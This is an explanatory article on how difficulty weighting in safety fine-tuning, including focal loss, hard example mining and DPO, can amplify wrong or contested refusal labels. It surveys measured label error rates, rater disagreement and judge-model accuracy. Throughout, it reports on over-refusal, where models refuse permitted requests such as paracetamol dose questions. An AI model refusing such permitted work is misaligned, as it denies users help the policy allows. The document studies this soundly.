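# Risks of emphasizing hard examples when safety labels are noisy

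## What is hard-example weighting, and what can be wrong with a safety label?

Safety fine-tuning is the part of training that teaches a language model which requests to refuse and which to answer. It uses examples with safety labels, which record a judgment that a prompt or response is safe or harmful, or that the model should refuse or answer. People supply some of these labels and other models supply many, and both make mistakes. Hard-example weighting, also called difficulty weighting, is any method that gives more influence on training to the examples the model does badly on. The idea comes largely from image recognition, where it solved a real problem. It is more doubtful in safety training, where a model may do badly on an example because it has not yet learned something it should, or because the label is wrong.

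### How a model learns to refuse

Most safety training comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline as supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. Each example pairs a prompt with a written response, a refusal for a harmful request or an answer for a harmless one, and training makes the written response more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts what the dataset records. For one example,

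loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label (here, the whole recorded response). With natural logarithms the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. It has no upper limit. It also contains no term for whether the recorded response is the right one.

Those responses often come from a model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) summarizes OpenAI's recipe for its o1 and o3 models. A reasoning model receives the safety policy with each prompt and generates its reasoning and an answer. A judge model, which labels responses as harmful, harmless or refusals, discards the unsafe answers. The new model is then trained to produce the remaining responses from the same prompts without the policy, so it also learns to imitate any harmful answer the judge model missed.

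Preference training uses a prompt with two responses, one recorded as better than the other. The most common method that works directly on such preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to do without a separate reward model. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point. Write y⁺ for the response recorded as better, y⁻ for the other, π for the model's probability and π₀ for the frozen copy's. The margin is

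margin = β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ]

with β a constant that sets how costly it is to move away from the starting point. A logistic function turns the margin into a probability p that y⁺ beats y⁻, and the loss is again −log p. At the start the two models are identical, so every margin is zero, p is one half and the loss is 0.69. A margin of −2, where the model has come to favor the response recorded as worse, gives a loss of 2.1; a margin of +2 gives 0.13.

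In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own sampled responses, called rollouts, rather than on written target responses, and a judge model scores each rollout. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), the judge is GPT-4o. It gives a high reward for refusing a harmful prompt and a penalty for complying, and it penalizes refusing a harmless prompt. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a reward of up to 1.5 for safe behavior on a harmful prompt. On sensitive but permissible prompts, it gives 1.0 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. A safety label can therefore be wrong in two ways. Someone may have misclassified the prompt, so that the wrong rule applies to all its rollouts, or the judge may misclassify a single rollout.

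### What counts as hard

A hard example is one on which the model does badly by a stated measure. Loss requires the least extra computation, since training already computes it. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists four kinds of measure used for language models: loss, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), scores from a separate reference model, and length.

A second measure of difficulty is how often the model fails over repeated attempts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used it in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 harmful prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training), and three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. A prompt's difficulty is the share of its responses that were judged harmful. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open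 model from Meta, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful response and five always did. The researchers dropped both groups, the five because they had no safe response to imitate. The harder half of the remaining 2,388 prompts began at a failure rate of about 9%, or six responses in 64, so a prompt can count as "hard" even if the model handles it properly nine times in ten.

The third measure tracks whether a model learns an example late in training, or learns it and then forgets it. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, in which a classifier misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly. How late a network first learned an example and how often it forgot it were only moderately correlated (rank correlation 0.56). In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and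 colleagues (2020) measured the probability a model gave to each example's recorded label after each pass through the data, then computed the mean and spread. They called examples with a low mean and little spread hard to learn, because the model's predictions consistently differed from the label. They called examples with a large spread ambiguous, because the predictions kept changing. Many of the hard-to-learn examples turned out to be labeling errors.

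Loss and failure rate can disagree about which safety examples are hard. Suppose the recorded response to a harmful prompt is a long, carefully worded refusal, but the model always refuses that prompt in a few blunt words. The loss on the recorded text is high and the failure rate is zero. Or suppose the recorded refusal is the model's own stock sentence, which it produces in 58 of 64 rollouts while complying in the other six. The loss is then low, but the prompt still falls in Gupta and colleagues' harder half.

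Difficulty for a model also has little to do with difficulty for people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated how hard test questions were from which models failed them, and found little or no correlation with human ratings on most datasets. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) compared possible signals of difficulty on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Sentence length, rare words and other surface features barely predicted which examples were hard for three language models to learn, but the spread of the annotators' votes did track the models' loss and confidence. The comparison used 3,647 examples about inference, not safety, but it gives some reason to expect disputed examples to be concentrated among the hard ones.

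### Three ways to act on difficulty

Once each example has a difficulty score, a developer can multiply its loss by a weight, keep only the hardest examples, or sample hard examples more often. The best-known instance of the weighting approach is the focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^g log p

The new factor (1 − p)^g is close to 1 when the model does badly and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. The exponent g controls how fast it shrinks, and g = 0 gives the ordinary loss. With g = 2, the setting that worked best for Lin and colleagues, an example at p = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its ordinary loss, while one at p = 0.5 or below keeps at least a quarter.

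Lin and colleagues had too many easy examples. The type of detector they studied checks up to 100,000 locations in an image, and only a few contain an object. As an invented but plausible example, suppose 100,000 background patches have p = 0.99 and ten objects have p = 0.1. The background contributes a total loss of about 1,005 and the objects about 23, so training mostly improves the detector on examples it already classifies well. Under the focal loss with g = 2, the totals become roughly 0.1 and 19. Statisticians usually handle outliers with a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. Lin and colleagues state explicitly that the focal loss does the reverse.

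Online hard example mining selects the examples with the highest loss for training. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) developed it, in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, for detectors that first propose candidate regions, where background could still outnumber objects by 70 to 1. At each step the network computes the loss on all of the roughly 4,000 regions from two images, sorts them by loss, removes near-duplicates and updates only on the 128 worst. An earlier form of the method dates from the 1990s, when builders of face detectors added their system's false alarms to the training set. Shrivastava and colleagues note that the sorting helps with classes of object that training neglects, because their loss rises until they are selected again. A region with a wrong label would also be selected again as its loss rose.

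Safety training has adopted all of these methods. Gupta and colleagues cite hard example mining as their precedent and train on the harder half of their prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) uses weights. It requires the probability of refusal to stay above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe one. Each example's weight is a multiplier that grows while the model violates the requirement on that example. Because outliers could make these requirements too strict, the method can also loosen the requirement on individual examples, but it adds a penalty for doing so.

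Sampling is common in reinforcement learning, but the favored prompts are often those of medium difficulty. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) samples a prompt in proportion to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the model's estimated success rate. The weight peaks at v = 0.5, where it is eleven times as large as at v = 0. Prompts of medium difficulty are favored because many current algorithms learn by comparing rollouts for the same prompt, as *expo* (2026) explains. If all the rollouts fail, they earn the same reward and the comparison provides no learning signal. Other methods raise the weight steadily with difficulty, so "training on hard prompts" can mean different things.

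None of these schemes checks whether the label is correct. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that methods for noisy labels favor low-loss examples, which are more likely to have correct labels, while methods for imbalanced data favor high-loss ones. A dataset that is both noisy and imbalanced violates the assumptions of each kind of method. Safety data may well fit this description, with many obvious requests, a few instructive borderline ones, and some wrong labels.

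### Wrong labels and contested labels

A written policy might permit general information about medication safety unless the user gives a sign of intending self-harm. Under that policy, the correct label for the prompt "How many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for an adult?" is "answer". If the dataset records "refuse", the label is wrong in the sense that a competent person can show the mistake by checking it against the policy.

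A label might be wrong at random, because a rater pressed the wrong key or a script shifted a column by one row. A request for a bread recipe is then as likely to be mislabeled as any other harmless prompt. Researchers call the noise symmetric when every label flips with the same probability, and class-conditional when the probability depends only on the true label. For example, raters may mark 10% of harmless prompts "refuse" but only 2% of harmful ones "answer".

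More often, the content of the prompt presumably causes the mistake. The paracetamol question shares words with questions from people in danger, and a hurried rater or a crude judge model may react to "tablets" and "dangerous". Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, define this as noise whose probability depends on the individual example as well as its true class, and observe that ambiguous examples attract more of it. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, argued on statistical grounds that errors in real datasets are unlikely to depend on class alone. Random errors contradict one another across similar prompts, but errors caused by content repeat, so a model can learn a pattern from them, such as refusing questions about dangerous doses because most of them are labeled "refuse".

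A vaguer policy might say that the model must not provide information that facilitates self-harm. One careful rater thinks of a parent who has found an open packet and marks "answer", while another thinks of a user in crisis and marks "refuse". Such a label is contested, because neither rater has made a mistake and checking their work against the policy doesn't settle which answer is right. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement among safety annotators to three sources. The first is misunderstanding the task or doing it badly, for instance by judging the whole exchange when the instructions ask about the response alone, and this produces wrong labels. The other two, ambiguous policy wording and real differences in values, produce contested labels. They acknowledge that these two are hard to separate, because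 clarifying a vague rule usually means taking a side. The usual practice of majority voting hides these disagreements, because it records a three-to-two split and a unanimous verdict as the same label.

Label noise here includes both wrong and contested labels, but only the wrong ones can be corrected. Part of the problem is that refusal training requires a binary choice between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 gives full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question reads like an engineering problem, but refuses when the same facts are requested more bluntly. Their replacement for refusal training scores the safety of a response from 0 to 1, so a borderline case can at least get an intermediate score.

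### The two directions of error

A harmless request labeled "refuse" trains the model to over-refuse, which means refusing requests that the policy allows. In imitation, the target response to the paracetamol prompt is a written refusal. In a preference pair, the refusal is marked as better than the helpful answer, and in reinforcement learning, the refusal is rewarded. A harmful request labeled "answer" trains unsafe compliance in the same ways. Unsafe compliance should raise the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. This rate doesn't detect over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect score of zero. Detecting both kinds of error therefore requires testing on harmless prompts too, preferably ones that look harmful.

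A wrong label can also affect how a model responds to other prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that safety-trained models were more likely to reject harmless queries the closer those queries were in meaning to cues the models had learned to associate with refusal. A wrong "refuse" label on the paracetamol question could plausibly lead a model to refuse questions about ibuprofen or about doses for children.

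But correct labels can have a similar effect. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning in which every harmful prompt was paired with a refusal and every harmless one with a helpful answer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the updates from harmful prompts closely resembled one another. They were also more similar to the updates that would teach the model to refuse risky-looking harmless prompts than to those that would teach it to answer them. Learning to refuse harmful prompts thus pushed the model toward refusing harmless ones that looked risky. A rise in over-refusal after safety training therefore does not by itself show that the labels were wrong.

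## How often are safety labels wrong or contested?

Published estimates of the share of labels that are wrong or contested run from under 1% to about a third. Much of the variation comes from what researchers counted. Some checked labels against a written policy, some compared one rater with another, and the broadest survey used an algorithm to find mistakes.

### Wrong labels in public datasets

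In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels across 11 datasets, which they built from five public sources. Seven of the datasets came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments, with one dataset for each kind of offensiveness that raters had scored. The other four contain conversations with language models. Two of these, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, came from Peking University, and two came from the AI company Anthropic, one on harmlessness and one from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke a model into harmful behavior).

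Their method needs no human checking. It converts each text into a vector that represents its meaning and finds the texts with the most similar vectors, assuming that close neighbors share the same true label. The researchers counted how often labels agreed among pairs and groups of three neighbors, then solved for the error rates that would produce those counts. They used these rates to decide how many labels to flag in each class, and flagged the ones that matched their neighbors' labels least.

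The share of flagged labels ranged from 2.2% for obscenity in Civil Comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. It was 12.4% for the red-team data, 7.0% for BeaverTails and 4.5% for SafeRLHF. The two highest figures partly reflect how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. Anthropic's harmlessness data record which of two conversations is less harmful, and the researchers labeled the less harmful one "harmless" and the other "harmful", even if both were harmful. They also split the red-team conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation, so one exchange is labeled "harmful" even though the user only wants help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. Without these two datasets, the average falls to about 4.5%.

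In a human check on Civil Comments, the method appeared to raise many false alarms and miss many label errors. In-house raters reviewed 1,000 comments whose toxicity label the method had flagged and 1,000 whose label it had not. They rejected the original label for 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the others. Since the method flagged only about 5% of all comments, the error rate for the whole dataset would be near 20% at these proportions, about four times the published figure. Many of those labels are probably contested, though, because Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its original raters had called it toxic, even if most had not.

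A more direct audit also found high rates. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) used a system of language models that debate whether a response breaks a written policy to flag suspicious labels. Three human auditors unanimously overturned the labels of 14.7% of a BeaverTails sample and 14.4% of a sample from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations. They reviewed only flagged cases, so these figures leave out any errors the system missed. Some of the reversals may reflect a change of policy, because the system applies published industry policies, while the BeaverTails raters used their own list of 14 harms.

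Other datasets look much cleaner. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two computer science students reviewed 128 items from a new dataset for training safety classifiers. One accepted every label and the other rejected one. A sample that small could easily contain no errors even if 1% of the labels were wrong, and people are more likely to agree with a label they are shown than to choose the same one themselves. In *ATBench* (2026), five reviewers checked every item in a benchmark of AI agents' behavior, after automatic filtering had removed many mistakes. They changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the type of failure, so the broad verdict seems easier to get right.

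Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset has a different problem, because a label can correctly identify the less harmful of two responses even when neither is acceptable. Crowdworkers saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, without being given a definition of harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations labeled less harmful and judged each one on its own. They considered 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed to understand or had produced nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but better than the alternative.

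The crowdworkers may still have chosen correctly, since they only had to compare two responses. But DPO usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, as it did for Chehbouni and colleagues, and at that stage even a correct preference label can train the model to imitate a harmful answer.

### How often raters disagree

More than 70 crowdworkers labeled BeaverTails, and each exchange in its larger release received an average of 3.34 ratings. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *BEAVERTAILS* that the crowdworkers agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an exchange was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which response was less harmful. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement on either question, so the preference labels are far more contested than the safety labels. The smaller release, of about 30,000 exchanges, had one rater per exchange, so it contains no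 record of disagreement.

Experts and crowds can differ even more. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe responses. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers identified 19 of these raters as careless. A trust-and-safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label and the crowd majority differed on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. The crowd was more lenient even though a rater's verdict counted as unsafe after one "yes" to any of 16 questions, including some about political opinions and product endorsements.

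Untrained raters don't always disagree with experts because they overlook violations. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse for about 1,000 AI-generated images. Most experts rated 25% of the images safe when a diverse crowd rated them unsafe, and the two groups differed most about bias. The researchers suggest that the experts' policy may have gaps. Because experts label according to a policy, a crowd that disagrees with them may be mistaken or may be noticing something the policy omits. Ordinary training data may well be less contested than the 34% in DICES suggests, because that figure comes from deliberately provocative conversations, half of them chosen because they were already labeled "unsafe".

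Language models also give conflicting safety labels. Oesterling and colleagues had five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Qwen) label the BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the responses. The researchers infer that a new team of human raters could change 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels. This estimate assumes that people disagree at least as much as models do, and that drugs and weapons are typical of the other categories.

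How much raters disagree depends heavily on the category. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote a long "constitution" for each category of harm, with decision rules and worked examples; the one for harassment exceeds 300 lines. Three people and three models from different companies used these constitutions to judge whether the user had harmful intent in 392 test conversations. The table gives the share of conversations on which each trio was not unanimous.

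| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Nonviolent crime ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, so people can dispute many of its boundaries. Hate speech is easier to define in a sentence.

### Why raters disagree

Oesterling and colleagues found examples in DICES of all three of their sources of disagreement, which they call operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. The operational failure was that some raters judged the user's hostility rather than the chatbot's response. Policy ambiguity arose when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, because the policy did not settle whether this was safe. The experts counted it as safe, while some raters thought it let a harmful statement stand. An example of value pluralism was a chatbot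 that responded kindly to a user who argued that the Earth is flat, then moved on to another topic. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it.

To find such patterns without asking raters to explain themselves, the researchers fitted a small, readable model to each rater's labels. They had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, merged these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", and represented each text by the concepts it contains, about ten on average. For DICES they made a separate list that also covers what the user and the chatbot do. Each rater's model predicts "safe" unless the concepts provide enough evidence of harm. One version adds up nonnegative weights, and another uses rules of the form "unsafe if the text contains A and B, or if it contains C". Comparing two raters' rules shows what one objects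 to and the other accepts.

In a controlled test, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. The fit is looser on real labels. For the five language models, the fitted models reproduced between 71% and 83% of the BeaverTails labels. The share they missed is about as large as the disagreement they are supposed to explain, so a difference between two sets of rules could arise by chance in the fitting. To check for this, the researchers tested whether the rules unique to one demographic group applied to the conversations on which that group differed from others, and found that they usually did.

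Berlin and Swanda provide strong evidence of policy ambiguity. They had GPT-5.4 label the same conversations under several definitions of the same category, including four published by companies and industry groups. Changing the definition changed between 21% and 59% of the labels for nonviolent crime, but at most 2% for hate speech. Because the model and conversations stayed the same, the wording of the definitions accounts for nearly all of the difference in labels.

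Berlin and Swanda also found two systematic human failures among the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. First, people treated the categories as mutually exclusive. Someone who had labeled a conversation as financial harm would not also label it as nonviolent crime, even though it met both definitions. Second, people reacted to alarming surface features, such as a death threat with no identifiable target or harsh political criticism of a public figure, without working through the written criteria. Berlin and Swanda attribute these operational failures partly to the constitutions being too long for a person to hold in mind, and they argue for using models instead. But they wrote the constitutions with AI assistance and refined them until models agreed, which may have favored the models in this comparison.

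### Disagreement rates are not error rates

The BeaverTails crowdworkers disagreed about safety 18.3% of the time. Suppose that every exchange has one right answer and that each rater misses it independently with probability e. Two raters then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

A disagreement rate of 18.3% would imply that e is about 10%, but both assumptions can fail. If the policy doesn't settle how to label an exchange, two raters can disagree without either being wrong. In the extreme case, all the disagreements are over contested labels and the error rate is zero. The raters may also share a mistake. If they all mistake a question about paracetamol doses for a request from someone in danger, they agree on a wrong label. The disagreement rate alone therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the share of wrong labels.

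The same caution applies to the models whose labels agreed so often on nonviolent crime, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Berlin and Swanda used models from different companies to reduce that risk. They also report that labels produced with the constitutions matched expert rulings better than those produced with shorter definitions.

Majority voting removes some wrong labels. If three raters each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting corrects far fewer shared errors, such as judging the user's messages instead of the chatbot's response, because several raters may make the same mistake.

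When a label is contested, the majority vote can depend on which raters were chosen. If 40% of a large pool of raters would call a response harmful, three raters chosen at random will produce a "harmful" majority about 35% of the time. With a hundred raters, the label would be more stable, almost always "safe", but it still wouldn't show that 40% would disagree. Disagreement with the majority also varies systematically between demographic groups. In the DICES dataset, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had distinctive rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn about those objections.

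### How accurate are judge models?

Suleymanov and colleagues tested two widely used open judge models, WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard, on samples from eight benchmarks. Average accuracy was 86% for WildGuard, 77% for Llama Guard 4 and 75% for Llama Guard 3, though it varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard was right on all 50 responses in a set of successful attacks, but on only 66% of the ToxicChat sample. Llama Guard 4 was right on 94% of XSTest, which contains many harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on 50% of BeaverTails. Wrong labels in the benchmarks account for part of these differences. If 14.7% of the BeaverTails labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score about 85%.

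Safety judges disagree more about longer conversations. *MUSE* (2026) compared WildGuard with a judge based on GPT-5.2. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 single exchanges, but on only 62.1% of 290 turns from longer attempts to wear down a model's refusals. Agreement on those turns rose to 77.9% when partial compliance also counted as harmful, so much of the disagreement was about how to label partial compliance. The high agreement on single exchanges partly reflects how few of those responses were harmful. The published agreement statistics imply that WildGuard missed roughly half of the responses that the other judge marked as harmful.

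Prompts that disguise a harmful request also raise the error rate. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested seven judges on 37,660 responses to Chinese prompts. Several strong models supplied the reference labels, and three human experts audited a sample. On plain requests, most judges differed from the reference labels less than 8% of the time in most categories of harm. On disguised requests, six of the seven differed from them 14% to 24% of the time in every category.

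The seventh judge, PolyGuard, did far worse. On three kinds of role-play prompt, it flagged between 98.7% and 99.95% of safe responses as unsafe. Using it as a source of rewards would penalize a model for almost every safe response to such prompts. WildGuard instead mostly missed unsafe responses. Across all the disguised prompts, it caught only 23% of them, while flagging only 3% of safe responses. Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of unsafe responses and flagged 8% of safe ones. Some of these judges may have done worse because the text was in Chinese, so the exact rates may not apply to English.

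Some judges also mislabel refusals as harmful. For *SARSteer* (2025), human raters checked a language-model judge on 500 responses and found 43 false alarms and three misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused, then explained the danger, offered advice on prevention or suggested a legitimate alternative. The judge apparently based its labels on the topic. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that a classifier from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, also marked 28% of refusals as harmful. Training a model with rewards from such a judge could teach it to refuse curtly rather than considerately.

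### Do errors gather in borderline cases?

This claim is circular if "borderline" means a case on which raters disagree, so testing it requires an independent sign that a case is borderline. Where such signs exist, they mostly support the claim for contested labels. People and models both disagreed most about nonviolent crime, the category with the least settled boundaries. WildGuard and the GPT-5.2 judge disagreed much less once the definition specified how to classify partial compliance. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators label responses under a single policy. The annotators were unanimous on every response to ordinary instructions, but on only 64% of responses to attacks that merely hint at their goal.

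Role-play is an exception, since the same annotators were unanimous on 92% of responses to a well-known role-play attack. In the data from Yang and colleagues, only 465 labels ended up disputed, and 365 of those came from two of the 21 kinds of disguise, neither of which involved role-play. PolyGuard's failures on role-play prompts therefore look like plain errors on cases that people find fairly easy.

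The evidence on wrong labels in general is mixed. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) compared WildGuard with a human annotator on 540 responses. They agreed on 97.2% overall. Agreement was also 97.2% for harmless prompts that tend to provoke over-refusal, compared with 96.1% for harmful prompts and 98.3% for ordinary harmless ones. The high scores on XSTest are consistent with this. Part of the reason may be that these prompts only look borderline and were written to be clearly harmless on a careful reading. It also matters that the judge is labeling a response, which can be obviously a refusal or obviously helpful even when the prompt is delicate.

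Many wrong labels are clear mistakes that difficult policy questions cannot explain. Zhu and colleagues found a list of insults for French people labeled "safe" and a reply that "You cannot legally hack Amazon" labeled "unsafe". In Suleymanov and colleagues' study, Llama Guard 4 misjudged half of the 50 responses to one type of attack, although all three annotators had agreed on every one.

Wrong labels seem to be more common among examples that are hard for models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that images on which vision models fail are more likely to have wrong labels, and that the share of wrong labels grows as the criterion for selecting hard images becomes stricter. The closest evidence for safety data is the human check on Civil Comments, where raters rejected 41.5% of the labels that contradicted similar comments and 18.9% of the rest. A model trained on similar examples is also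 likely to do badly at predicting labels that contradict those examples.

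## Why does weighting by difficulty favor wrong labels?

A wrong label often looks hard because the model has learned the right rule. Suppose most of the medication questions in a dataset are labeled "answer", but one question about paracetamol is labeled "refuse" by mistake. Once the model has learned the general pattern, it may give "answer" a probability of 0.9 on the paracetamol question too. The recorded label then has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.3, so the example looks hard, and it looks harder as the model learns the policy better. Difficulty weighting increases the example's influence. Ordinary training already gives such examples more influence, so it matters how much the weighting adds and whether the model learns anything from the addition.

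### The push from a single example

Training adjusts a model by following the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. Before a model produces probabilities it computes a score, or logit, for each option. With two options, let z be the logit of the recorded label minus the logit of the other. Then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), and the slope of −log p with respect to p is −1/p. Multiplying them gives

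d(loss)/dz = −(1 − p)

Each example therefore pushes z upward with a force of 1 − p. At p = 0.95 the push is 0.05, and at p = 0.1 it is 0.9, which is 18 times as large. When the recorded label is a written response, the same formula applies to each token (a word or piece of a word), where p is the probability of that token. In a mistaken refusal, most of the push probably falls on the first few words, because the rest is easy to predict once the refusal has begun.

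The gradient depends on the push on the logit and on how the logit changes with the model's parameters. The second part is determined by the prompt and the network alone. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a wrong label therefore affects the gradient only through the push, which is the difference between the predicted probability and the label. A wrong label reverses the direction of the push, and the reversed push is large when the model is confident in the correct label.

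Difficulty weighting multiplies this push. If the training code computes a weight of (1 − p)² and treats it as a fixed number, the push becomes (1 − p)³. The focal loss goes a little further, because its weight also changes with p and so adds a term of its own. From the derivative that Lin and colleagues give, the size of the push is

(1 − p)^g × (1 − p − g p log p)

Because log p is negative, the last term increases the push, and by a larger proportion at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.1.

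### A thousand examples

In this invented example, a model is partway through training on a dataset of 1,000 examples. Of the 940 with correct labels, it handles 800 well (p = 0.95) and is still unsure about 140 (p = 0.5). The other 60 have wrong labels that contradict what it has learned (p = 0.1). The table shows the total size of the pushes from each group, with the group's share of the overall total in parentheses.

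| Group | Plain cross-entropy | Fixed weight (1 − p)² | Focal loss, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy, correct | 40 (24%) | 0.1 (0.2%) | 0.3 (0.3%) |
| 140 hard, correct | 70 (43%) | 17.5 (29%) | 41.8 (39%) |
| 60 wrong | 54 (33%) | 43.7 (71%) | 66.1 (61%) |

Under cross-entropy, the loss −log p, the wrong 6% of the labels already supply a third of the total push. The fixed weight raises their share to 71% and the focal loss to 61%, mostly because the push from easy examples almost disappears. The fixed weight slightly reduces the push from each wrong label, but it reduces the other pushes more. The shares matter more than the totals because developers train most language models with optimizers that rescale each update according to the recent size of the gradients.

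Keeping only the examples with the highest loss has a similar effect. The top 100 include all 60 wrong labels and only 40 of the hard, correct ones. A developer who kept just those 100 would raise the share of wrong labels from 6% to 60%, and the wrong labels would supply 73% of the push.

The wrong labels' share of the push also grows as training continues. At the start, if the model gives every recorded label the same probability, the wrong labels supply 6% of the push under any of these schemes. Later, the easy examples might reach p = 0.99 and the hard, correct ones p = 0.9, with the wrong labels still at 0.1. Plain cross-entropy would then give the wrong labels 71% of the push, the same share that the fixed weight gave them earlier, and either form of difficulty weighting would give them more than 99%. In this example, the main effect of difficulty weighting is to cause the problem earlier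 than ordinary training would.

These figures assume that the model confidently disagrees with the wrong labels, but it may be undecided on borderline prompts. If the 60 wrong labels also have p = 0.5, their share is 21% under plain cross-entropy and 30% under either form of difficulty weighting. That share can't exceed 30%, because wrong labels make up 60 of the 200 examples at p = 0.5 and any weight based on p alone treats all 200 alike. Difficulty weighting therefore does less damage here. For the same reason, loss no longer helps to find the errors, so a filter that removes high-loss examples would be less useful.

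Weighting by difficulty favors wrong labels only when they are a minority of the labels on prompts that the model treats as similar. If raters wrongly marked 60 of 70 harmless questions about doses "refuse", the model would learn that pattern, so the 60 wrong labels would look easy and the 10 correct ones hard. Extra weight on hard examples would then favor the correct labels.

### The weighting built into DPO

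DPO weights preference pairs by difficulty without any added term. Its loss is also −log p, so the same derivation applies with the margin in place of z. The push on a pair is

1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^margin)

or sigmoid(−margin), where the sigmoid is the logistic function. The full gradient for a pair is this weight times β times the direction that makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, restate this gradient in order to propose a variant that reduces the weight on misranked pairs.

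Every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half, whatever the model believed beforehand. Suppose one pair wrongly favors refusing to answer the paracetamol question. As the model learns from correctly labeled pairs about similar questions, the margin on the mislabeled pair may fall below zero, which raises its weight. A pair at a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.953, and a pair at +3 has a weight of 0.047, about a twentieth as much. Most of that gap comes from the falling weights on the correct pairs, which can drop almost to zero, while the weight on the mislabeled pair can at most double.

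The size of the gap depends on β. To reach a margin of −3 with β = 0.1, the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities must move by 30 from its starting value. With β = 0.01, the value Liu, Yu and colleagues used for one of their two models, it must move by 300. If margins range only from −0.5 to +0.5, the hardest pair has 1.6 times the weight of the easiest. Two DPO runs on the same mislabeled data could therefore differ considerably in how much they favor the errors.

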